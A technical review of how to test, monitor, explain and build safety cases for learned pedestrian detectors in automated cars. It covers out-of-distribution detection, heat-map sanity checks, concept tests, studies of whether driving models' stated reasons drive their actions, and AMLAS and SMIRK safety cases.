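An ensemble can help distinguish an unclear image from a gap in training. The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their outputs. If five networks all give a figure a 58 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, their agreement suggests that the image is unclear. If three give 90 per cent and two give 10 per cent, the average is still 58 per cent, but the disagreement suggests that their training didn't determine the answer. *The Road to Safety* reports that ensembles often outperform other methods of this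 kind, though running several networks takes a lot of computing power. On a powerful desktop graphics card, Abou Haidar and colleagues measured only 4.1 scans per second for PTv3, the best network in their merged-class test on nuScenes. The nuScenes lidar produces 20 scans per second, so even one copy is too slow. Engineers can save time by letting the networks share most of their layers or by training one smaller network to imitate all of them.

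Another method uses distance to recognise unfamiliar objects. The network represents each object as a list of numbers, and similar objects have similar lists. The developer calculates the centre of each class in the training data and treats an object far from every centre as unfamiliar. This needs only one network, but according to the review, distance doesn't necessarily reflect how wrong the network will be. Self-supervision may improve this kind of recognition. The 2019 study of self-supervised learning found that, on photographs, self-supervision detected unfamiliar images better than fully supervised methods. Houben and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that researchers had done little work on unfamiliar inputs for object detection, which a car needs.

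Researchers compare methods by setting each one's threshold so that it catches a fixed share of unfamiliar examples, say 95 per cent, and then measuring the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary examples that also trigger it. A detector that runs ten times a second processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, there would be more than 500 false alarms for every real one. The developer could require the alarm to last for ten frames in a row, which removes brief false alarms but delays the warning by a second.

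These three methods can also miss errors that come from training on unlabelled data. In the invented example, the student was trained on thousands of people in dark clothing whom the teacher had left unmarked, so it learned to treat them as background. For such people, the student's confidence will be high, the distance from the training data will be small, and an ensemble trained on the same pseudo-labels will mostly agree. The methods are designed to detect gaps in the training data, but these people are in the data with the wrong labels.

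### What a runtime monitor can do with a warning

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) reviews monitors that look for perception errors while the car drives. A monitor can examine the raw sensor data, the network's internal activations, its final output or a combination of these. Some monitors use the network's confidence, while others estimate how far the detector's accuracy has dropped, compare the outputs of different sensors or algorithms, or draw on past perception performance in similar conditions.

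Comparing outputs is the most promising way to catch missed detections of the people in dark clothing. If the lidar records a solid object in the lane and the camera detector reports nothing, the monitor can issue a warning without identifying the object. But Yatbaz and colleagues point out that the method fails when too few of the outputs are right, which could happen if both sensors' networks learned from the same labels.

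How a car can respond to a warning depends on its level of automation. A Level 3 car can ask the driver to take over, and a Level 4 car can carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. Slowing down is a milder option that also gives the sensors more time. Houben and colleagues suggest that the car could respond by switching between networks specialised in city streets and motorways. None of these responses helps much if the warning comes half a second before a collision. Unnecessary stops on a motorway are also dangerous, so the monitor's false-alarm rate is part of the safety claim.

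Abrecht and colleagues list monitoring for unseen data as a possible way to reduce the risk from objects missing from the training set. Monitoring reduces the need for training labels more than the need for test labels, because the developer has to show that the monitor works. To do so, the developer needs dozens of known misses, as with a second sensor, and a good detector produces that many only over tens of thousands of labelled pedestrians. The developer also needs a separate set of misses to tune the warning threshold.

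Adding artificial fog can make the detector miss people whose positions the developer already knows, which produces failures with little effort. A monitor trained on these failures may learn to recognise artificial fog rather than the detector's mistakes, so the developer should use real failures for the final test.

### Writing a testable robustness requirement

A claim that a detector is "robust to bad conditions" is too vague to test. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose listing the conditions and applying the same performance requirement to each. Their position paper reports no experiments, but the procedure is concrete.

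Experts first list everything that could degrade the camera's image and give each factor a few possible states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The paper's table has 22 factors under five headings: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the car. The experts also note which factors occur together, to remove impossible combinations. The six factors under use have 144 combinations, of which 108 remain. The other four headings have 72, 36, 12 and 24, for a total of 252 situations.

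Each situation then becomes part of a requirement. In Shahbeigi and colleagues' example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions, under the listed conditions. The invented developer could require its detector to find at least 99 per cent of these pedestrians in every situation. Finding all of 300 different people would support that claim for one situation, so testing the whole list would take 75,600 examples.

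The developer doesn't have to label all of these separately. It could mount a clean camera beside one with a scratched or dirty lens, label the clean images and copy the boxes across, with a small correction for the different position. The same 300 people could then serve for many situations, with real instead of simulated damage. This works for faults in the camera but not for fog or darkness, which affect both cameras.

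The 252 situations cover combinations only within each heading, so a scratched lens and low light never appear together. Combining all five headings would give about 80 million situations, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Their table also describes only the camera. If the developer adds adults, children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing as four separate groups, the 252 situations become 1,008 and the test needs about 302,000 examples. The developer will run out of examples of the rarest groups long before reaching that total.

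If the developer cannot test a situation, it can exclude it from the operational design domain, but the car then needs a way to recognise that situation. This is easier for some situations than others. For example, a car can check its lens for scratches before it sets off, but it can't rule out encountering children during the drive.

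## Experiments on whether explanations of perception can be trusted

No developer can test every combination of lens, weather and pedestrian. An alternative is to show that a detector finds people for the right reasons, such as their shape rather than the crossing they are standing on. This argument holds only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the detector makes its decisions.

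### Who needs an explanation

An engineer looking for a fault can use explanations as leads even if they are often wrong, as long as she can easily check them by changing the image and running the detector again. A safety assessor is reading an argument written by people who want approval, so he also has to know how often the explanation method was right in cases where the true cause was known.

A crash investigator needs to find the cause of a single event, perhaps months later. The original sensor data and the exact version of the detector are probably more useful than any stored explanation, since the investigator can rerun the detector with, for example, rain or a parked van edited out of the data. A passenger mostly wants a short sentence at the right moment, such as that the car is waiting for a cyclist. A plausible but false sentence would be just as reassuring, so passengers' satisfaction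 is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### How heat maps work

A heat map colours each pixel according to how much it supposedly influenced the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how much the pedestrian score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A refinement called integrated gradients starts from a blank image, fades the real image in, and averages the gradient along the way:

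importance of a pixel = (its value − its value in the blank image) × average gradient

When the blank image is black, as it often is, a black pixel has an importance of exactly zero whatever the network does with it, so the map cannot highlight a black coat at night. A developer worried about people in dark clothing has to choose a different blank image, and the map changes with that choice.

Other methods need no access to the inside of the network. *RISE* (2018) hides random parts of an image many times, runs the network on each version, and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts this to detectors, which output many boxes at once. It scores each altered image by how closely any of its detections matches the original detection. Explaining one box this way takes many runs of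 the network, which is fine for offline analysis but too slow in a moving car.

### Tests of heat maps

*RISE* rejects testing a heat map by whether it highlights the area inside a box that a person drew, because the box shows where the object is, which may not be what caused the network's decision. If a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings, for example, a faithful map highlights the stripes and would score worse against the box around the pedestrian than an unfaithful map that highlights her body. Even perfect pedestrian labels therefore can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers use other tests.

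In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new heat map after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. They also shuffled the training labels, trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

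Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. So did the coarse maps that GradCAM draws from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes and learns nothing from data. With integrated gradients, the sign of each pixel's influence became random almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The outline remained because the formula multiplies by the image itself. An engineer judging the map by eye could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

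A map that passes the test depends on the network but may still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers also disagree about what failing the test shows. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which guided backpropagation passed a modified test that used images with several objects or parts of objects. Researchers still use the original test, for instance on a newer type of network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

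Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the randomisation test to three object detectors and four heat-map methods, using 15 everyday photographs. They drew separate maps for an object's class and for the position of its box, and rated by eye how much the maps changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5 with every method. Faster R-CNN scored 1 with the two versions of guided backpropagation and 5 with the two versions of integrated gradients. The result therefore depended more on the detector than on the method, and it also varied between classes of object. A developer can't rely on a method's good results on another network and has to repeat the test on its own network, specifically for pedestrians.

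The pass mark in this experiment was a matter of judgement. The paper concludes in one place that all the methods pass and in another that Faster R-CNN fails. Fifteen photographs are also too few for an assessor to rely on.

The deletion test from *RISE* checks more directly whether the highlighted pixels matter. It removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the network's confidence falls. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. Suppose the hypothetical detector reports a pedestrian with 90 per cent confidence, which drops to 30 per cent when the top tenth of the pixels is removed, to 10 per cent after two tenths and to zero after three. The area is 0.085. If the map were useless and the confidence fell in a straight line, reaching zero when the last pixel was removed, the area would be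 0.45. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds pixels, the most important first.

These tests need no human labels, which helps a developer who has few. However, an image full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because of the holes rather than the loss of important pixels. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention earlier work that found measures of this kind statistically unreliable. A sensible control is to remove the same number of pixels elsewhere in the image and compare the two drops in confidence.

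### Testing for human concepts inside the network

A heat map can highlight a pedestrian's legs without showing whether the network responded to their shape, their movement or the colour of the trousers. Concept-based methods try to explain the response in terms people understand. The best known is TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test for the concept "zebra crossing", an analyst runs photographs of crossings and random photographs through the network, which turns each photograph into a list of numbers at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists, and the direction that best separates them represents the concept.

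The analyst then takes images of pedestrians, moves each one's list of numbers slightly in that direction, and checks whether the pedestrian score rises. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does:

TCAV score = images whose pedestrian score rises / all pedestrian images tested

If the score rises for 90 of 100 images, the result is 0.9. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the necessary control, which is to repeat the procedure with random photographs in place of the concept. The concept counts as relevant only if its result differs significantly from the results for the random photographs.

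The shortage of labels is a problem here too, because someone has to collect examples of each concept. The invented developer, for example, has only about two labelled frames for the concept "wheelchair". It could use photographs from elsewhere, since, as *FastCAV* (2025) points out, the example images can be independent of the training task and data. But photographs from the internet usually show their subjects closer up, and are brighter and better composed, than frames from a car's camera. The classifier may therefore learn to separate good photographs from bad ones, and the resulting direction would have little to do with wheelchairs.

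Small sets of examples also make the separation misleading. Suppose the developer has 50 photographs of wheelchair users and 50 random ones, and the layer describes each with 1,000 numbers. With so many more numbers than photographs, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the network has learned nothing about wheelchairs. The developer therefore has to measure the separation on photographs that were not used to fit the classifier, which requires more examples. *FastCAV* explains that analysts read poor separation as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. That is reasonable with plenty of good examples, but with twenty poor ones, the examples themselves may be causing the poor separation.

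### Finding concepts without labels

Self-supervised pre-training makes it harder to name what a network's features respond to. A network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, for example, trains without labels such as "pedestrian" or "kerb". ACE, which *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes as an automated version of TCAV, looks for concepts without human supervision. It cuts images into segments, runs each through the network, and groups those for which the network produces similar lists of numbers. One group might contain wheels, another tree trunks and another legs.

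Without concept labels, someone still has to inspect the concepts by hand to work out what each group shows, as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes. This isn't much work. If ACE finds 200 groups and a person spends five seconds on each of 20 segments per group, naming them all takes under six hours.

The more serious limitation is that the network defines which segments are similar. If it can't distinguish a person in a dark coat from a shadow, ACE will put both in one group, and someone who looks at 20 segments from that group will probably see 20 shadows and name the group "shadow". Unsupervised methods can find concepts that the developer hadn't thought of, but they are poor at revealing concepts that the network lacks. The developer needs labelled examples of people in dark clothing to discover that the network lacks that concept.

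### Written reasons from driving models

Some newer driving systems produce explanations in words. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and a vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car. For example, a vision-language-action model might write that a cyclist is merging from the right and then output a path along which the car slows down. The sentence is easy to read and appears to cover both what the system perceived and why it acted.

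*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets three conditions for treating written reasoning as an explanation. The steps must have a causal effect on the conclusion, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must follow appropriate standards, such as logic. A driving model's statement that it is slowing for a cyclist fails the first condition if the model would have slowed regardless of what it wrote, and the second if it slowed because the car in front braked.

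Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether models' answers depend on the images. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about 19,200 frames. They tested 12 models on normal images, images damaged in 15 different ways, and black images. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects in the scene are moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

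| Who answered | Normal image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |

Four of the seven models did about as well on black images as on real ones. Xie and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge and to clues in the questions, which state which camera recorded the object and where in the frame it was. Another cause is that some answers were much more common than others. In the dataset they started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own behaviour, so they rebalanced the dataset. The other three models did much worse on black images, which is encouraging because it means their answers depended on the picture.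 Two scored below chance, perhaps because they often gave no valid answer.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test still works and takes almost no resources to run. It also reveals a problem with scoring explanations by how good they sound. Another language model graded the answers, including the quality of their explanations, and gave GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 without. When the question mentioned that the image was damaged, several models answered that they could not tell, but they rarely gave this answer otherwise.

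### Whether the car acts on its stated reasons

A model can describe the scene correctly and still choose its path based on other information. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 examples, leaving out different inputs. One version received images and the car's recent motion and route, and wrote reasons before planning. It scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulated driving over three seconds. A version with neither images nor reasons scored 92.5. When the researchers kept the images and reasons but removed the motion and route, the score fell to 79.2. When they replaced the decision in the written reasons with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.2.

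The result reflects the driving test as much as the model. A car's recent motion predicts most of what it will do in the next three seconds, and the version without images collided in 2.5 per cent of cases, against 2.2 per cent for the full version. Since a model can pass this test without images, the test gives it no incentive to use them. But Song and colleagues also mirrored the recorded sideways motion, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for turning one way but planned a path the other way.

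*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four finished models without retraining them. The researchers edited each model's stated reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. Models can react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

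In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by only about 3 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect, about 16 per cent, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. In Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, changing the meaning had an effect of 14 to 19 per cent. Manalu and colleagues call this coupling between text and path weak, but the largest effect moved the end of the path by about two metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. A small effect can also be desirable. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone edits the text to say that the road is clear, a safe car should ignore the text, although the text would then be a poor explanation of its driving.

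The researchers also compared the direction each model stated with the side its path ended on. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 cases, although editing its text hardly affected its path. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and route instructions. Agreement between a reason and an action is therefore weak evidence that the reason caused the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Under their definition, if a model's stated reasons determine its actions, the two must match, but a model whose reasons and actions match may still compute its actions without using the text.

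Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than a coin toss. This probably overstates the problem, because on a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of its original heading. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, took the lane into account when they checked 150 of the same model's reasons by hand. They rejected 50 reasons, 43 of them for making claims about the scene that the images didn't support. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the other 100 cases.

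Yu and colleagues also found that a mismatch between the reason and the path can be a useful warning. Seven of the 26 paths that did not match an acceptable reason were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. A monitor could warn whenever the two do not match, without any reference labels. But even a monitor that detected mismatches perfectly would have raised 19 false alarms and missed two of the nine unsafe paths, and it would first have needed a way to reject unacceptable reasons. One annotator made most of these judgements alone.

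The most encouraging result comes from Manalu and colleagues, who used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, in more than 400 cases across three models. The models' new reasons never described the removed object as still present. So these models' reasons respond to what is in the picture, at least for the objects they mention. The test can't cover objects that a model never mentions, such as a pedestrian.

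### No reference labels for reasons

Developers often train models to write reasons using examples written by another model. For Song and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4.1 received the images, correct data about the scene and the path the human driver went on to take, and wrote an explanation of that path. People reviewed about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back two. They could judge whether an explanation suited the scene, but not whether it was the driver's real reason, because nobody had asked the driver. A model trained on these automatic labels learns to write the explanation GPT-4.1 would write after seeing the path. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) mentions another system trained on machine-written reasons, and adds that free text is hard to turn into rules that software can check.

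Paying people to write better reasons would not solve this. People can label a pedestrian they see in a picture, but they can't see what inside a network caused its decision. *SIFT* (2026) likewise says of language models in general that nobody can directly observe whether a reason is faithful. Researchers can only approximate faithfulness, for instance by having experts review the reasoning or by planting a decisive clue that the text doesn't mention.

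Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to judge whether the scene, the reason and the action fit together, and used its judgements to train a driving model. The driving model's faithfulness score was 4 per cent higher than a leading method's, and it responded 1.6 times as well to edited rare scenes. The second result is more convincing because it measures what the model does when the scene changes. The researchers also proved that a consistency score can't certify that the reasons are faithful.

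### One shortcut a heat map would expose and one it would miss

Suppose the model that labels the invented developer's million frames finds most of the people on lamp-lit zebra crossings at night, but few of those elsewhere. The detector trained on these labels learns to classify a dim figure as a pedestrian on white stripes and as background on plain road. It scores very well when tested against automatic labels from the same model.

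An engineer draws heat maps for 50 of a pedestrian detector's night-time detections and notices that the crossing stripes are bright in most of them. She takes 200 detections that a person has confirmed as real pedestrians, paints over the stripes, and runs the detector again. It misses 120 of the 200. When she instead paints over an equal area of plain road, it misses six. She now has good evidence that the detector uses the stripes as a shortcut, and knows that people should next label random night frames away from crossings.

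Suppose the labelling model misses people in dark clothing at night wherever they stand, and the detector does the same. It produces no detection, so there is nothing to explain. The engineer could request a heat map of the pedestrian score where such a person is standing, but she would need a reference label to know that someone is there. Even then, the map might highlight the person's outline and look right, because the network used the correct pixels but learned the wrong answer for them. The map could also pass the randomisation and deletion tests, since it is faithful to the network. A concept test for dark clothing might reveal the problem if the engineer thought to test for it and had the necessary photographs.

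Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a similar problem by planting shortcuts in training data. Heat maps, concept methods and a method that ranks influential training examples were all ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the shortcut, such as a blurred background, had no visible location. Heat maps also suggested shortcuts in networks that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, but acknowledges that there is no agreed way to compare such methods. Neither study concerns automatic labels. The developer could plant a shortcut in its own labels to at least measure how well its engineers find equally obvious ones.

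### Explainability as a condition of approval

The International Transport Forum wants AI systems in vehicles to explain their decisions, and Japan is concerned that end-to-end systems are hard to understand. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, also think safety and explainability are harder to address in such systems, because they lack separate modules that engineers can validate and interpret. The best argument for requiring explanations is that tests cannot cover every case. If no test set contains enough wheelchair users, knowing how the detector recognises people might be the only evidence of how well it recognises wheelchair users.

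The argument against requiring explanations is that a car's behaviour is what hurts people, and regulators can test behaviour. On this view, a detector that nobody understands but that finds 9,999 in 10,000 pedestrians is better than an intelligible one that finds 99 in 100. The experiments mostly support this argument, at least against a general duty to explain. A manufacturer could satisfy such a duty with fluent sentences from a model that does as well on black images as on real ones. A duty to supply heat maps would be no better if the method produced much the same map for an untrained network. Either rule could make approval less reliable, because assessors would tend to trust a system that came with apparent explanations.

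The reply doesn't resolve the concern about wheelchair users, because testing a detector's behaviour reveals little about how it handles people missing from the tests. Explanations also reveal little about this until someone finds images of wheelchair users and checks how the detector responds, which is itself a behavioural test. The engineer's check with painted-over stripes and the one with the truck removed from the road are behavioural tests too. A workable rule would not require manufacturers to offer explanations, but anyone relying on one in a safety case would have to support it with interventions like these and report every result. They would also have to keep the sensor data and network versions that investigators need to rerun a crash.

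Under such a rule, explanations could support fairly narrow claims. If the developer paints out the crossing under 300 different pedestrians and the detector still finds all of them, the detector probably depends on crossings for fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians in scenes like those. If an investigator reruns a crash without the low sun and the detector now finds the cyclist, the sun was very likely part of the cause. Explanations can't establish a miss rate, and they can't show that a detector has no shortcuts left, because an engineer can only test the shortcuts that she or her software has identified.

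## Worked safety cases for learned perception

A manufacturer that wants approval under the new UN rules has to combine its test scores, label audits and explanations in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the invented detector finds at least 99 per cent of pedestrians within 60 metres at night". Evidence is usually a document, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also states the remaining doubts.

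Suppose the detector found all 300 different people in a night-time test. That is enough to support the 99 per cent claim only if the 300 are a random sample of the people the car will meet and the reference labels left nobody out. Both conditions need their own evidence, but an argument that omits them can still look complete.

Developers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the claim that the system is acceptably safe at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation is a widely used way to draw it. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that this notation shows how an argument is organised but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that companies sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made.

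### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York method, adds a procedure for producing the evidence. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work on a learned component into six stages. Developers end each stage by building part of the argument from a template, and they return to earlier stages whenever a later one reveals a problem. The method mainly covers networks trained on labelled examples before use, and it takes the safety requirements for the whole car as given.

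In the first stage, scoping, the developer decides which of the car's safety requirements apply to the detector. If a simple rule already brakes for any solid object in the lane, the car depends less on the detector for safety. In the second stage, the developer turns those requirements into ones that engineers can test on a network. Some of the guidance's examples come from a safety case for detecting pedestrians at crossings, which Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch and several York researchers published in 2020. One requires the detector to identify anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 93 per cent. Another requires the box drawn around each person to be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

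In the third stage, the developer writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, then collects separate datasets for development, its own tests and verification. In the fourth stage, it trains several candidate networks, picks the one that best meets the requirements, and logs decisions such as which confidence threshold to use.

In the fifth stage, verification, people outside the development team test the network on the verification set, which the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect this set to look for realistic ways to make the network fail. Such a set contains too many hard cases to measure the miss rate on ordinary roads, so the invented developer would need a second, random set for that. The verification team can also use mathematical proof, but proofs about images often cover very little. For example,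 a proof that the output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount is almost no evidence of how well the detector works in rain.

In the last stage, deployment, the developer installs the network, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios and plans for the errors it expects. In one of the guidance's examples, a detector has to be right 80 per cent of the time, and the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. But if the detector misses the same people in every frame, voting won't correct the error. The developer must also monitor the safety case's assumptions, such as that the car drives only in daylight, while the car is in use.

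### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues present what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its creators. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, one neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian and a second checks whether the object resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes if both checks succeed and the result passes some simple plausibility rules.

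The operational design domain is very simple, covering only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needs 34 items, including requirements, datasets, test results and arguments.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The second can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent it. They adapted most of their requirements from the pedestrian-crossing case. The 93 per cent accuracy target came from an example in AMLAS, though they report checking that it suited SMIRK.

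The simulator produced both the images and the labels. Scripts moved eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, directions and distances, and moved five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, through 20 each. The simulator records which pixels belong to each figure, so SMIRK automatically met the crossing case's requirement that every pedestrian in the data be correctly labelled. KITTI would not have met it, because its annotators left out one pedestrian for every four they labelled.

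The researchers trained the detector on three of the figures, all adults, and used two more for their own tests. They kept the last three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the detector ran the verification tests. The verification set has more than 200,000 images with a pedestrian, but they show only those three figures, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector finds people who look different.

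The table gives the verification results with and without the network that rejects unfamiliar objects. Borg and colleagues calculated the first two rows as shares of all images at the given distance.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection of unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
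| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, about half of them on pyramids. Rejecting unfamiliar objects solved that problem but raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows at most 1 per cent of sequences to contain more than one miss, while the results table allows 3 per cent. SMIRK's 2.3 per cent meets only the looser limit. One of the figures may be an error, but the paper reports that SMIRK meets every requirement.

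The 3.2 per cent is also an average of very different results for three human figures, each of which appears in about a third of the images. Rejecting unfamiliar objects caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. SMIRK therefore missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of his images at that distance, which is above the limit of 7 per cent. Presumably his work clothes looked too unlike those of the three training figures. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for the boy, whom they considered the most troublesome case, and found that SMIRK met them.

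This percentage may understate the consequences, because once SMIRK rejects an object as unfamiliar, it continues to reject that object whatever later frames show. A single rejected frame could therefore prevent the car from braking for that person at all.

This did not happen in the tests of the whole system. The researchers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker. It also ignored the basic shapes in all 13 scenarios that tested for unnecessary braking.

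The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit them at almost full speed. Neither collision violated the safety requirement, because SMIRK only has to start braking when a collision is imminent. A car that brakes too late to help could therefore still meet the requirement.

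Borg and colleagues have not systematically analysed how their safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. They acknowledge that the simulated roads contained only objects placed by a script, so the detector trained on very few things that could be mistaken for a pedestrian. They also acknowledge that all the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and that different signatures might have changed the results.

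The project's industrial partners were also reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the researchers removed most records of which partner did what. An assessor of a real car would need those records to check, for instance, whether the people who labelled the test data were independent of those who trained the detector.

### What other published frameworks reveal about labels

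The pedestrian-crossing case sets explicit labelling rules, which SMIRK reuses. The limits on box size are useful instructions for annotators. The rule that every pedestrian must have a correct label is unrealistic for real recordings, and a developer would have to replace it with a limit on the share of pedestrians left unlabelled in each important group.

Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, have published a framework based on possible causes of failure. It lists fourteen safety concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the network, and the network's evaluation. The list explicitly covers semi-supervised and self-supervised training. Each concern starts a causal chain. In an invented example, the labelling model misses people in dark clothing, so the detector trained on its labels is weak at detecting them. When such a person steps into the road at night, the detector gives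 a wrong output and the car fails to brake.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that developers should start from the causes of perception errors, because the same error can have different causes that need different remedies. Better labels might help if the detector misses a pedestrian because of its training data, but if low sun dazzles the camera, the car needs another sensor.

Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the British self-driving company Wayve, offer a template that covers the whole life of a self-driving vehicle, from requirements through testing to use on the road. It divides each phase into steps, and for every step the developer considers six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Labels would probably come up twice, as a material when the developer trains the detector and as a measurement when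 they test it. Separating these uses is helpful because cheap labels may be good enough for training but not for testing.

A framework like this shows outsiders which claims a company should argue, but they would need the completed safety case to learn how the company labelled its test frames and how many errors those labels contain.

### Which claims automatic labels weaken

Under AMLAS, a developer has to show that all three datasets meet their requirements. If the hypothetical developer had a model label its million training frames, this would affect the claims about relevance, completeness, accuracy, balance and independence differently.

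Relevance means that the data match the conditions in which the car will drive. A million frames from the developer's own cars strengthen this claim for the images, because they show the right streets through the right cameras. The labels may be less relevant. A labelling model trained mainly on American streets may have no class for trams, and the supplier of a foundation model may not disclose its training data. Instead of examining the training data, the developer can compare the model's labels with human ones on a random sample from each main condition in the domain. The comparison doesn't cover conditions missing from the sample, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the labelling model changes.

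Completeness means that the data cover the variations the car will meet. Developers usually check this by counting examples of each combination of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already give 16,856 combinations. The counts can mislead when the labels are automatic. If the data contain 50,000 people in dark clothing at night and the labelling model misses nine in ten of them, the developer would still count 5,000 examples, which looks like enough.

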